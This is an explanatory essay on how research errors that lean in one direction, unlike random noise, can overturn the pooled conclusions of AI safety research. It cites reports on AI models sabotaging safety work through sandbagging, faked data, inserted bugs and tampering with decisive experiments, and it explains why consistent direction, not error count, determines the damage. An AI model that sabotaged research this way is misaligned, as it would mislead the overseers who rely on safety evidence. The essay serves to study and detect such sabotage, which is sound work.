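# Directional Bias and Random Error in Cumulative Harm to Research Programs

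## What it means for research errors to lean one way

In statistics, a study's error is the gap between the figure it reports and the true figure. Almost every study has some error, because samples are limited, code contains bugs and researchers have to make judgement calls. Scientists cope by relying on many studies. A research program is a body of studies whose results people combine to answer a common question. The combined answer can be far more accurate than any of the individual studies or nearly as wrong as they are, depending largely on whether their errors point the same way.

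In an invented example, a hundred teams measure how much a training method reduces the rate at which a language model lies. The true reduction is 2 percentage points. Every team makes an error of exactly 5 points, so each reports either a reduction of 7 points or an increase of 3. The method is expensive, and developers have agreed to adopt it only if the reduction is at least 4 points.

If mistakes are equally likely in either direction, about fifty teams report the 7 and about fifty report the increase. The average is close to 2, and the developers rightly do not adopt the method. If instead eighty teams err upwards and twenty err downwards, the average is 5 and the developers wrongly adopt the method, even though no team has made a bigger mistake than before.

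### Random error and directional bias

The teams in the first case suffer from random error, or noise, which varies in direction from case to case and so averages towards zero. The second case also has directional bias, which pushes results the same way on average, so averaging doesn't remove it. The pooled estimate is the average of all the studies' results. The margin is how far the pooled estimate must move before the conclusion changes, which is 2 points in the example. Directional consistency, written p, is the share of errors that push a given conclusion the same way (0.5 in the first case, 0.8 in the second). The net lean is the share pushing one way minus the share pushing the other, or 2p − 1. In the second case the net lean is 0.6, and multiplying it by 5 points gives the 3 points by which the pooled estimate is off.

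A standard identity separates the two sorts of error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Let T be the truth, E the estimate, and m the average of E over many imagined repetitions. The error E − T is the sum of (E − m) and (m − T), so its square is (E − m)² + 2(E − m)(m − T) + (m − T)². The middle term averages to zero because E − m does, by the definition of m. The average squared error is therefore the variance, which measures how much the estimate varies between repetitions, plus the square of the bias, which measures how far m is from T.

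With the invented numbers, one study from the scattered program has a bias of 0 and a variance of 25, so its mean squared error is 25. One study from the leaning program has a bias of 3 and a variance of 16, so its mean squared error is 9 plus 16, which is also 25. The programs differ in mean squared error only when their studies are averaged, because averaging n independent studies divides the variance by n but leaves the bias unchanged.

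| Studies averaged | Mean squared error, errors scatter | Mean squared error, errors lean 80 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 9.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 9.016 |

The leaning program gains almost nothing from studies after the first few dozen, and its error would not be apparent from its own data. In the scattered program, a conventional 95% interval around the pooled estimate runs from about 1 to 3 points, which includes the true value. In the leaning program, the interval runs from about 4.2 to 5.8 points, which excludes both the true value and the developers' 4-point line. This interval is also slightly narrower, because agreement among eighty teams makes an estimate look more precise than agreement among fifty.

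Two common remedies for research error are replication, which means repeating a study to see whether its result holds, and ensembles, which combine separate estimates from several analysts or AI models into one answer. Both reduce variance, but they reduce bias only to the extent that the repeated studies or the ensemble's members do not share it. *Alignment is not solved*, a newsletter essay on automating alignment research (the work of making AI systems behave as intended), suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times to gain confidence in them. This is sound advice when the errors are random, but if the model misreads the data in the same way on every run, fifty replications give little more reason for confidence than one.

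### The same bug under different questions

An error has a direction only in relation to a conclusion. Suppose a scoring script counts every answer it cannot parse as honest. Two models lie in 20% and 15% of their answers, and the script fails to parse a tenth of each model's lies and a tenth of its honest answers. It reports lying rates of 18% and 13.5%. The bug is harmless to someone asking which model lies less, because the order is unchanged, but someone asking how often the first model lies will get an estimate that is 2 percentage points too low.

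Suppose a researcher uses the script to test a training method that has no effect on lying but makes answers messier, so that 30% of them fail to parse. The first model's measured rate drops from 18% to 14%. The method appears to work, and every team that borrows the script will see the same apparent improvement.

The number of bugs in a body of research is therefore a poor measure of how far off its conclusions are. A hundred bugs that bias different questions in different directions may leave the overall picture about right, while one bug in a shared tool can bias the whole picture. To do this on purpose, someone would need to know, for each study, which way a given flaw shifts the result that people care about.

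### Three kinds of damage

The most obvious harm is a wrong conclusion. The pooled estimate crosses the decision threshold, and people adopt a method that does not work or drop one that does.

Noise usually slows progress. If the noise doubles, researchers need four times as many studies to reach the same precision, and in the meantime they follow up effects that aren't real. This can waste a great deal of work, but the researchers know that they do not yet have an answer.

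A field has false confidence when its researchers are surer of a conclusion than they should be, even if the conclusion is right. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes a similar distinction. A research effort may fail to find a way to align the next AI system, and people may know that it failed. Or it may produce a compelling safety assessment with undetected critical errors, and people then deploy the system believing that they have succeeded. In the paper's example, an AI agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Scheming looks unlikely if the ten papers are treated as independent evidence, but they may all share one assumption about how such agents work.

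In a hypothetical set of ten papers, if each independently has a one-in-five chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a one-in-five chance of being false, the chance is one in five. Treating the papers as independent in the second case greatly understates the risk, even if no paper contains an error of its own.

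### Intent, and how the harm is spread

Errors also differ in their causes. An honest error, such as a mistyped number or an unlucky sample, has no cause that favours one answer. An unintended slant occurs when something in the way people or machines do the work favours one result, though nobody wants it to. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. The agent has no motive for revealing this, but if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the mistake will make models look safer each time an agent repeats it.

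Their broader worry is that developers train AI agents on human approval. Where human judgement is unreliable, this training leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. These mistakes do not necessarily lean one way, but they will if reviewers accept welcome results more readily than unwelcome ones.

Sabotage in the ordinary sense is deliberate. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) gives deliberately inserted bugs and intentionally flawed experiments as examples of how an AI model might sabotage safety work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the AI developer's assessment of catastrophic risks from its own models, also applies the word to a model that alters the results of safety research "inadvertently". That wider usage is reasonable for the pooled estimate, since 3 points of bias do the same damage whatever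 their origin. Intent matters more for prediction, because a deliberate saboteur can target the studies that count and avoid the ones that people check, whereas bias from a bad habit is not targeted in this way.

Harm may be concentrated in a few decisive acts or spread over many small ones. The *Risk Report*, published in February, treats these as separate routes to catastrophe. In the concentrated version, a model tampers with a small set of experiments in ways that predictably reverse their outcomes. This takes few acts, but each is difficult because the model must find an experiment that matters, spoil it and escape notice. In the diffuse version, the model does what Anthropic calls sandbagging, or deliberately performing poorly. It writes buggy code, fakes data, runs needlessly slow experiments, proposes unpromising ideas and gives false answers to small questions. Each of these acts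 is easy, but to do catastrophic damage the model would have to commit them very often, without doing so that much more often than in its other work that researchers would investigate.

Anthropic infers from this that the more often a model has to misbehave in unrelated settings, the more one would expect it to have consistent, coherent aims. The company's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, found no sign of such aims. It therefore counts the model's likely lack of inclination as strong protection against diffuse harm but only moderate protection against concentrated harm. It rates monitoring as weak against diffuse harm and moderate against concentrated harm. The inference is reasonable for deliberate sabotage, but a lack of such aims gives no protection against an unintended slant, which needs only a shared habit.

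Anthropic's list of diffuse acts also mixes two of the harms. Slow experiments and poor proposals delay research, while fake data and false answers can mislead it, though they mislead it badly only if they lean one way. Anthropic's only figure for this route concerns delay. It thought sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to implement a specific experiment or safeguard, because people still took part in every critical piece of the work, but it expected that reason to weaken. A second report followed in August 2026. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on that report, says it still includes both the diffuse and concentrated routes, along with a caveat that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic meanwhile raised its overall rating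 of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

Another way to reason about diffuse harm is to count bad actions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an outline of how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use, assumes that effective research sabotage takes some minimum number of bad actions, Z. If continued training keeps the agent's error rate low enough, the agent cannot commit that many in the time available. The sketch allows for the worst case, in which the agent's remaining errors are coordinated. Without coordination, the same harm would presumably take many more errors, and how many more depends on how strongly they lean one way.

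### Why the question arises for AI safety research

Errors that lean one way can occur in any field, but they are a pressing concern in AI safety research partly because AI systems now do much of the work. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Treutlein and colleagues report that existing Claude models at Anthropic write research code, generate training data and help assess the alignment of newly trained models. Automation will probably advance unevenly. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) regards running experiments as the most obvious fit for current systems. He considers conceptual work, including benchmark design, harder to automate because it offers no verifiable signal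 of progress. Mistakes in benchmark design are also among the worst to have because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a flaw in a metric passes into all the later research that optimises against it.

The results also feed into decisions about the next system. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps produce the evidence that the next is safe. If that evidence looks good enough, the next generation is deployed and helps assess its own successor. Because of this kind of risk, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models for sabotage of safety research. They found none, though two of the models often refused to help. Other sciences have had time to recover from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an aether that carried light, until experiment and then relativity led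 them to abandon it. An over-optimistic safety assessment, however, may lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

The claim is that small errors, however many there are, leave a research program's conclusions roughly right if they have no common direction, but errors of the same size can overturn those conclusions if they lean one way. If so, an AI system trying to corrupt safety research through many minor acts would have to push consistently in one direction.

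The claim could fail because noise does not always cancel. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, and compared the best of them with ideas from experienced researchers. They note that the agents' score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150, and the top result among noisy scores is partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 5 points, choosing the highest score would make the winner look about 13 points better than it was, on average, even if nobody had pushed the scores in either direction.

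Research errors could also lean one way without anyone intending it. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more prone to this than human research, because agents share weights, training data and the reward models that shaped them. Copies of one model may err in the same direction without the coordination a saboteur would need, so the difficulty of that coordination may not be reassuring.

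## The arithmetic of how much consistency is enough

Suppose 400 studies each estimate what share of a chatbot's harmful answers a filter catches. The true share is 0.46, and the developers will release the filter if the pooled estimate reaches 0.50. Every study errs by 0.10, so it reports either 0.56 or 0.36. The developers will wrongly release the filter if enough of the errors are upward to raise the pooled estimate by 0.04.

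A simple model gives the proportion that is enough. Let n be the number of studies, s the size of each study's error and p the probability that an error points upwards, and suppose that the errors are independent of one another. An error adds s with probability p and subtracts s with probability 1 − p, so on average the pooled estimate moves by

ps − (1 − p)s = s(2p − 1)

This is the size of one error multiplied by the net lean. The number of studies does not appear in it.

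The pooled estimate also scatters around that average, because the share of upward errors in any particular set of studies will differ a little from p. The squared error of one study is s² whichever way it points. Subtracting the square of the average error leaves a variance of s² − s²(2p − 1)², which simplifies to 4s²p(1 − p). Averaging n independent studies divides this by n, and the square root gives the standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter:

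2s√(p(1 − p)/n)

If the errors have no directional bias (p = 0.5), this standard deviation is s/√n, or 0.005 for the 400 studies. A shift of 0.04 is then eight standard deviations from zero. For chance alone to produce it, at least 280 of the 400 errors would have to point upwards, which has a probability of less than one in a thousand trillion.

### Two thresholds

Someone who could see the direction of every error would notice a lean well before it changed the decision. Among n errors with no real direction, the net lean still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. By the usual two-standard-deviation convention, a lean is distinguishable from chance once 2p − 1 exceeds about 2/√n. That threshold corresponds to a p of 0.60 for 100 errors, 0.55 for the 400 in the example, 0.52 for 2,500 and 0.51 for 10,000.

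The decision changes only when s(2p − 1) exceeds the margin. In the example, 2p − 1 must exceed 0.04/0.10 = 0.4, so p must exceed 0.70. This threshold depends on the margin and the size of the errors, and it is the same for 40 studies as for 40,000. If the margin were wider than 0.10, the decision would not change even if every error pointed upwards.

| Directional consistency (p) | Expected shift | Chance that 25 studies mislead | Chance that 400 studies mislead |
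|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 2% | practically none |
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 15% | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.65 | 0.03 | 31% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 0.04 | about half | about half |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 73% | 99% |
| 0.80 | 0.06 | 89% | practically certain |

Adding studies makes the outcome more certain whether p is above or below 0.70. As a program grows, it becomes less likely to reach the wrong answer if p is 0.65, and more likely to do so if p is 0.75.

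With 400 studies, a full count would detect a lean between 0.55 and 0.70, even though a lean in that range does no harm to this decision. The range narrows in smaller programs and disappears when 2/√n equals the margin divided by s, which in the example happens at 25 studies. At that point, the weakest lean that could mislead is also the weakest that a count would detect. With fewer studies, a harmful lean could be mistaken for chance.

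A thin margin has the same effect. If the true share were 0.495, the margin would be 0.005, and a p of 0.525 would move the estimate across the threshold. Distinguishing such a slight bias from chance would take about 1,600 errors, four times as many as the program contains. Errors with no directional bias would still cross this margin about one time in six, so a close result is fragile with or without bias.

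### Errors of different sizes

The model treats every study alike, but in practice studies differ. A p of 0.70 can arise if every study has a 70% chance of erring upwards, or if 160 of the 400 studies always err upwards and the other 240 are equally likely to err in either direction. The net lean is 0.4 in both cases, so a saboteur who controlled the results of 160 studies could do as much damage as a modest upward tendency in all 400.

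If some studies contain no error, the errors in the rest must be more consistent in direction. If only half of the 400 studies contained errors, p among those studies would have to be 0.90. If fewer than 160 did, even perfect consistency would not be enough.

The damage depends on the average signed error, so the size of the errors matters as well as their direction. Suppose 350 studies have errors of 0.10 that scatter evenly, and 50 have errors of 0.32 that all point upwards. Only about 56% of the errors point upwards, yet the pooled estimate moves by the full 0.04. p summarises the damage well only when the errors are of similar size and the studies carry similar weight. Analysts usually give more weight to the more precise studies when pooling, which makes those studies the better targets.

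Zou and Ding (2026), in *Bias-aware meta-analysis*, give a formal counterpart to the margin that allows for this unevenness. They keep the standard pooled estimate but let each study have its own fixed bias, in either direction, up to a limit measured in units of a typical study's standard error (the scatter expected in its result from chance). In the worst case, every study is biased by the full limit in the same direction, and the pooled result is no longer statistically secure once the limit reaches approximately |t|/√J. Here J is the number of studies, and t is the distance from the pooled estimate to the threshold that matters, in standard errors of the pooled estimate.

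For the filter, t is 8 and √J is 20, so the limit is 0.4. The net lean is also 0.4, because both calculations divide a margin of 0.04 by a typical error of 0.10. Adding studies increases t and √J in proportion, so their ratio stays the same. Their exact condition gives a somewhat lower figure, about 0.32, because a result stops being secure when its confidence interval touches the line, which happens before the estimate reaches it.

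Zou and Ding object to random-effects meta-analysis, the usual way of handling studies that disagree. It allows each study to have its own true effect but assumes that these effects centre on the right answer, which means assuming no directional bias. They also calculate the smallest bias that would account for the disagreement among the studies. That is a useful warning when biases differ, but a bias that affects every study equally creates no disagreement, so the calculation would then give zero.

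### Classifying a sample of errors

An auditor could detect a lean of 0.70 without finding every error. Setting 2/√n equal to 0.4 gives n = 25. Among 25 errors drawn from such a program, 17 or 18 should point upwards, compared with 12 or 13 without a lean. A program without a lean would produce 18 or more only about 2% of the time.

Twenty-five errors is the bare minimum, since a program with p at 0.70 would reach 18 only about half the time. With 50 errors, the auditor would detect the lean in nearly four cases out of five, and with 100, in almost all. Classifying even 100 errors is little work compared with repeating 400 studies.

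The auditor must be able to find the errors and tell which way each one moved the result. This is easy enough for a bug in the code, because the auditor can correct it, rerun the analysis and compare the answers. A doubtful assumption is harder, because nobody may recognise it as an error or know what the result would have been without it. The sample of errors must also be fair. If researchers have already looked harder for mistakes in unwelcome results, most of the mistakes on record will be ones that pushed towards unwelcome results, and the program will appear to lean the opposite way from its true bias. Deliberate errors are a worse problem, because whoever made them had a reason to hide them. If one shared bug makes 25 studies go wrong, the auditor has learned the direction of only one error.

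### Harms that add up

Averaging protects a research program because each new study dilutes the ones before it, but some harms accumulate. Suppose each mistaken estimate of how long a computing job will take puts a project s = 0.10 days behind or ahead of schedule, with probability p of putting it behind, and the project fails if it falls 16 days behind. After n mistakes, the average total delay is ns(2p − 1). If mistakes are equally likely to put the project behind or ahead (p = 0.5), the standard deviation of the total delay is s√n.

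After 400 mistakes, the arithmetic is the same as for the filter. A p of 0.70 would cause failure, while random drift would have to be eight standard deviations from its mean to do the same. After 10,000 mistakes, a p of 0.508 is enough. The random drift then has a standard deviation of 10 days, so the project has about a 5% chance of being 16 days behind even if its mistakes have no directional bias. When the limit on a running total is fixed, the consistency required to exceed it falls as small errors accumulate, until random drift alone can exceed it.

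Often, no error in the opposite direction can cancel the harm. An hour that one agent wastes is not recovered when another agent errs, and a leaked secret cannot be made secret again. A saboteur who only wants to delay research therefore needs to cause many errors, but those errors don't need to share a direction.

### Correlated errors

The calculations so far assume that errors in different studies are independent. Real studies share datasets, software and training, so their errors are often related. The correlation between two errors, written ρ, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

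To see what correlation does to an average, take k checks whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum contains σ² once for each check and ρσ² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by k² gives

variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

As k grows, the second term in the bracket approaches zero but the first doesn't change, so the variance never falls below ρσ², however many checks there are.

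The effective number of checks is the number of fully independent checks that would have the same variance. Setting σ² divided by that number equal to the expression above, and rearranging, gives

effective number = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Correlation (ρ) | 10 checks are worth | 100 checks are worth | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
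| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Survey designers have long used this arithmetic. Interviewers visit clusters of neighbouring households to save on travel, and neighbours resemble one another. *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, Groves and Krotki, 1975) includes a worked example with 50 people in each cluster and a correlation of 0.10 within it. The variance is 5.9 times what independent respondents would give, so the 50 interviews are equivalent to between eight and nine independent ones. The same formula now appears in work on panels of AI judges, such as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), where the correlations can be high. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

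A shared random error behaves like a bias. Suppose that in the filter example, 160 of the 400 teams use the same scoring tool, which has a fault that was as likely to push results up as down, and the other 240 teams err independently. Nobody could predict which way the program will lean before the tool is built. Once it exists, all 160 teams err in the same direction, so the net lean is about 0.4 one way or the other, and the pooled estimate moves by about 0.04. The average correlation between two of the 400 errors is only 0.16. The variance floor gives the same shift, since the square root of 0.16 × 0.10² is 0.04. A shift of this size is an ordinary outcome with the shared tool, though it would be eight standard deviations out if all the errors were independent.

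*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a mathematical model of panels and other groups of fallible judges, makes the general point that in a single average, noise shared by the judges acts exactly like a shared bias. The model separates each judge's lasting preferences from the chance variation in each judgement. Twelve evaluators whose preferences correlate at 0.9 reduce bias only about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would, but averaging their scores reduces the chance variation to 0.29 of one evaluator's. The panel's scores are therefore much steadier than one member's but almost as biased, and someone who judged the panel by its steadiness would trust it too much.

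Reusing one dataset has a similar effect. In "many-analysts" projects, dozens of teams independently analyse the same data to see how much their choices affect the answer. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) points out that the teams' estimates all share the same sampling error, so pooling them with the standard formulas gives too small a standard error. Adding more teams can average out differences in analysis, but it does not reduce the sampling error they share.

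Correlation can also help when two checks tend to err in opposite directions. ρ is then negative, and the pair reduces error more than two independent checks would. Some evaluators arrange this when they use an AI model to compare two answers. The model may favour whichever answer comes first, so they run the comparison twice with the order swapped, and the preference cancels. Arbuzov notes that the swap does not remove a preference for longer answers, which favours the same answer both times.

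The effective number has one limitation that is easy to miss. Correlation measures whether errors vary together around their average, and a constant bias does not vary. A hundred studies could have errors with a correlation of zero, count as a hundred effective checks, and all lean upwards with a p of 0.70, as in the original model. Writing b for the bias common to all the studies, the complete account for n of them is

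mean squared error = b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Only the last term shrinks as the program grows.

### A correlation of 0.005

The most striking demonstration of how much damage a slight lean can do comes from opinion polling. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error of any sample average, whether or not anyone drew the sample at random:

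sample average − population average = r × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the population size, n is the sample size, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. r is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's value and whether that person is in the sample. Meng calls it the data defect correlation.

The derivation starts by assigning each person a marker R, equal to 1 for those in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The average of R is the sampled fraction, f = n/N. The sample average is the population average of the product of R and the value, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of the value leaves the covariance between R and the value, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that standard deviation by f gives √((1 − f)/f), which equals √((N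 − n)/n). The derivation assumes nothing about how people came to be in the sample.

Under random sampling r is tiny, typically around 1/√N, which is why a sample of a thousand can describe a country. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, r can be larger. Meng estimated it for the 2016 US presidential election using the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 people, by comparing the answers of respondents verified to have voted with the actual results in each state. The estimates centred near zero for Hillary Clinton's supporters and near −0.005 for Donald Trump's, meaning that Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to respond.

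He then imagined combining all the polls taken before the election into one sample of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. For a random sample the squared error would be about σ²/n. Equating this with the squared error in the identity gives an effective sample size of

f/(1 − f) × 1/r² = (1/99) × 40,000 ≈ 400

The 2.3 million answers would be no more accurate than 400 answers from a random sample. Their margin of error appears to be 0.06 percentage points but is actually about 5 points.

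Meng shows that a correlation of 0.005, which sounds negligible, can reflect a fair-sized difference in behaviour. If 1% of voters respond overall, it means that about 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. In a tied race the sample would put Trump at 47.5%, an error of 2.5 points. This error is so damaging because the sample seems much more precise than it is.

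The results by state support Meng's argument. If the same lean is present everywhere, the error measured in standard errors should grow with the square root of the electorate's size, giving a slope of 0.5 on logarithmic scales, whereas the slope should be zero if there is no lean. Meng found a slope of 0.44 for Trump, with a standard error of 0.09, and 0.15 for Clinton, with a standard error of 0.16. For Trump, the conventional 95% intervals contained the true result only in Washington DC, Hawaii and Vermont, and only barely. They missed by more in the larger states. These figures come from raw answers, which pollsters normally reweight to match the population. Meng argues that weighting seldom removes the problem, and very large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination later went wrong in much the same way.

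Research programs are smaller than electorates, so a correlation of 0.005 would do them little harm. Suppose researchers run 1,000 studies whose results have a standard deviation of 0.10, and publish 400. The correlation between a study's result and its publication would have to be about 0.33 to move the published average by 0.04. But research programs, like pollsters, have difficulty detecting such a correlation. Everyone in a sample has an R of 1, so the sample itself contains no direct information about r, and Meng could calculate it only because the election result was known. A research program needs a similar outside check, such as a sample of errors whose direction is known.

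### Random and malicious noise in learning theory

Computer scientists have proved related results about learning from faulty examples. In the standard framework, an algorithm is given labeled examples and must produce a rule that, with high probability, misclassifies at most a fraction ε of future cases. The task might be, for instance, to learn which of a chatbot's answers count as lies.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied random label noise, where each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the example and of the other labels. They showed that the algorithm can succeed at any η below one half by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. The correct rule disagrees only with the mistaken labels, a fraction η. A rule that is wrong about a fraction d of cases disagrees when it is wrong and the label is right, and also when it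 is right and the label is wrong. Its rate of disagreement is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

Any rule with an error of at least ε therefore disagrees with the labels more often than the correct rule does, by at least ε(1 − 2η). If 40% of labels are wrong (η = 0.4) and ε is 0.1, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of the examples and a bad rule with at least 42%. Enough examples will reveal even this small gap.

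The factor 1 − 2η is the share of correct labels minus the share of incorrect ones, so it is a net lean, this time towards the truth. The number of examples that guarantees success in Angluin and Laird's analysis grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². When 40% of labels are wrong, the algorithm needs 25 times as many examples as it would without noise. At 49% it needs 2,500 times as many, and at 50% the labels carry no information.

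Malicious noise is far harder to tolerate. An adversary who knows the correct rule gets to replace each example, with probability η, with anything it likes. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), proved that, under very weak conditions on the set of possible rules, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε unless η is less than ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 10%, the adversary must control less than about 9.1% of the examples. More data or computing power does not raise this limit.

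Their proof constructs two different truths that produce identical data. In the lying example, suppose two rules agree about blatant lies and plainly honest answers, but rule A counts flattery as a lie and omissions as honest, while rule B does the reverse. If A is correct, 90% of lies are blatant and 10% are flattery, and 90% of honest answers are plainly honest and 10% are omissions. If B is correct, flattery and omissions swap places.

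If an adversary controls one example in eleven, it can insert omissions among the lies and flattery among the honest answers when A is correct, and do the opposite when B is correct. Either way, the examples labelled as lies will be nine-elevenths blatant lies, one-eleventh flattery and one-eleventh omissions, and the examples labelled as honest will have a matching mixture. The algorithm cannot determine which rule is correct, and if it picks the wrong one it will misclassify 10% of the lies.

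Random noise at the same rate would leave it easy to tell which rule is correct. It affects every kind of example equally, so if rule A is correct, about ten in eleven cases of flattery still have the right label. The adversary puts all its errors in the two kinds of answer that distinguish the rules and none in the blatant lies. Only 9% of all examples are mislabeled, but half the labels on flattery are wrong, which makes them useless. The overall error rate can therefore be low even when the evidence that would settle the question is useless.

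Kearns and Li also prove that, given enough computing time, an algorithm that searches all the candidate rules can keep its error roughly proportional to the share of corrupt examples. An adversary who controls 1% of the data can therefore cause an error on the order of 1%. Studies that all err in one direction likewise move the pooled estimate in proportion to their share of the total.

Algorithms with limited computing time may do worse, especially if the adversary can choose its targets. In the malicious model, chance decides which examples the adversary may corrupt. In the "nasty" model, the adversary sees the whole dataset first and then picks the examples to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* They proved that the added choice makes essentially no difference for efficient algorithms that must cope with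 every possible distribution of examples. It can matter when the distribution is fixed in advance. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, an efficient algorithm can then learn some problems to high accuracy despite malicious noise at some rate, but no efficient algorithm can learn them even to 51% accuracy when the adversary picks its targets, even if it corrupts only a thousandth as many examples.

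## When undirected noise fails to cancel

Averaging removes random error only if every result enters the average and errors in one direction can offset errors in the other. Research often fails to meet one of these conditions, even when nobody favours a particular answer.

### Keeping only the striking results

Consider again the training method that reduces lying by 2 percentage points, which developers will adopt only if the reduction is at least 4. Suppose each study's estimate now scatters around the truth with a standard error of 2 points, and researchers publish only statistically significant results, meaning estimates at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A published study must then report a change of at least 3.9 points, nearly double the true effect. About 17% of studies meet this threshold, and their estimates average close to 5 points, so developers who pool the published studies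 will wrongly adopt the method.

Before publication, an error was as likely to overstate the reduction as to understate it, so p, the probability that an error overstates the reduction, was 0.5. Among the published studies, p is about 0.99, because any reduction large enough to publish is larger than the true one.

The exaggeration depends on a study's power, which is its probability of reaching significance when the effect is real. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that exaggeration always grows as power falls. Let θ be the true effect in standard errors, c the cutoff of 1.96, φ the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to the left of a point under it. The average size of a significant result then exceeds θ by

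[φ(c − θ) + φ(c + θ) − 2θ(1 − Φ(c + θ))] / [2 − Φ(c − θ) − Φ(c + θ)]

The denominator is the power. In the example θ is 1, so the expression is 0.254/0.170, or 1.49. The average significant result is therefore 2.49 standard errors in size, which is 5 points.

| Standard error | Studies reaching significance | Average size of their results | Share with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 52% | 2.8 points | practically none |
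| 2 points | 17% | 5.0 points | 1% |
| 4 points | 8% | 9.6 points | 9% |

Low power is common in medicine. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) estimated a median power of 13% across 23,747 randomized trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews. When a trial with that power reaches significance, it exaggerates the effect 2.9 times on average. They do not conclude that the trials were badly planned, since most trials have enough power to detect the benefit that doctors hope for, but many treatments turn out to do less.

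AI developers apply a similar filter when they test many versions of a model and publish the best score. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4. For the same paper, researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The reported intervals imply a standard error of roughly 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would look about 20 points better than it was.

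In this case, correlated errors limit the damage, because picking the best of several variants inflates the score less when they err together. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants can require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. Many rankings are weak even without selection. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims on another board, the Open LLM Leaderboard, that one model was better than its neighbour in the ranking, and 391 lacked statistical support before any allowance for hidden variants.

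### The dispute over measurement error

Significance is hard to reach with a small sample and poor measurements, and the few estimates that reach it will be large whatever the true effect. Some researchers instead reason that an effect found under these conditions must really be even larger than estimated. Eric Loken and Andrew Gelman criticised this reasoning in *Measurement error and the replication crisis* (*Science*, 2017). On his blog, Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2017), Gelman gives an example from the economist James Heckman, who had argued that small samples made the results of early childhood programs more impressive. Gelman also describes a very noisy study, with a power of 6%, in which any significant result would be at least nine times too large and would have a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction.

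Loken and Gelman simulated two variables with a true correlation of about 0.15 and added random error to both, so that a fifth of each variable's variance was noise. This lowers the expected correlation to 0.12. They reported that in small samples, most of the significant results from the noisy data were larger than the results from the same data without the noise.

Haslbeck objected in *Deconstructing ‘Measurement error and the replication crisis’* that measurement error lowers the estimate on average at every sample size. After corresponding with Loken and Gelman, he accepted that their argument applied only after selection for significance, though their scatter plots showed results without that selection.

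The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reopened the argument in 2023 on his blog, Replication Index, in *Loken and Gelman's Simulation Is Not a Fair Comparison*. He pointed out that the simulation selected the noisy results for significance but not the clean ones. Replication Index's *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis* reports 10,000 runs with samples of 50. The noisy result was the larger of the two in 59% of the runs where it was significant, while the clean result was larger in 81% of the runs where it was significant. Schimmack then simulated two laboratories that each published only their own significant results, one using a measure with 80% reliability and the other a measure with 50%. The laboratory with the better measure reported the larger correlation in 51% of comparisons.

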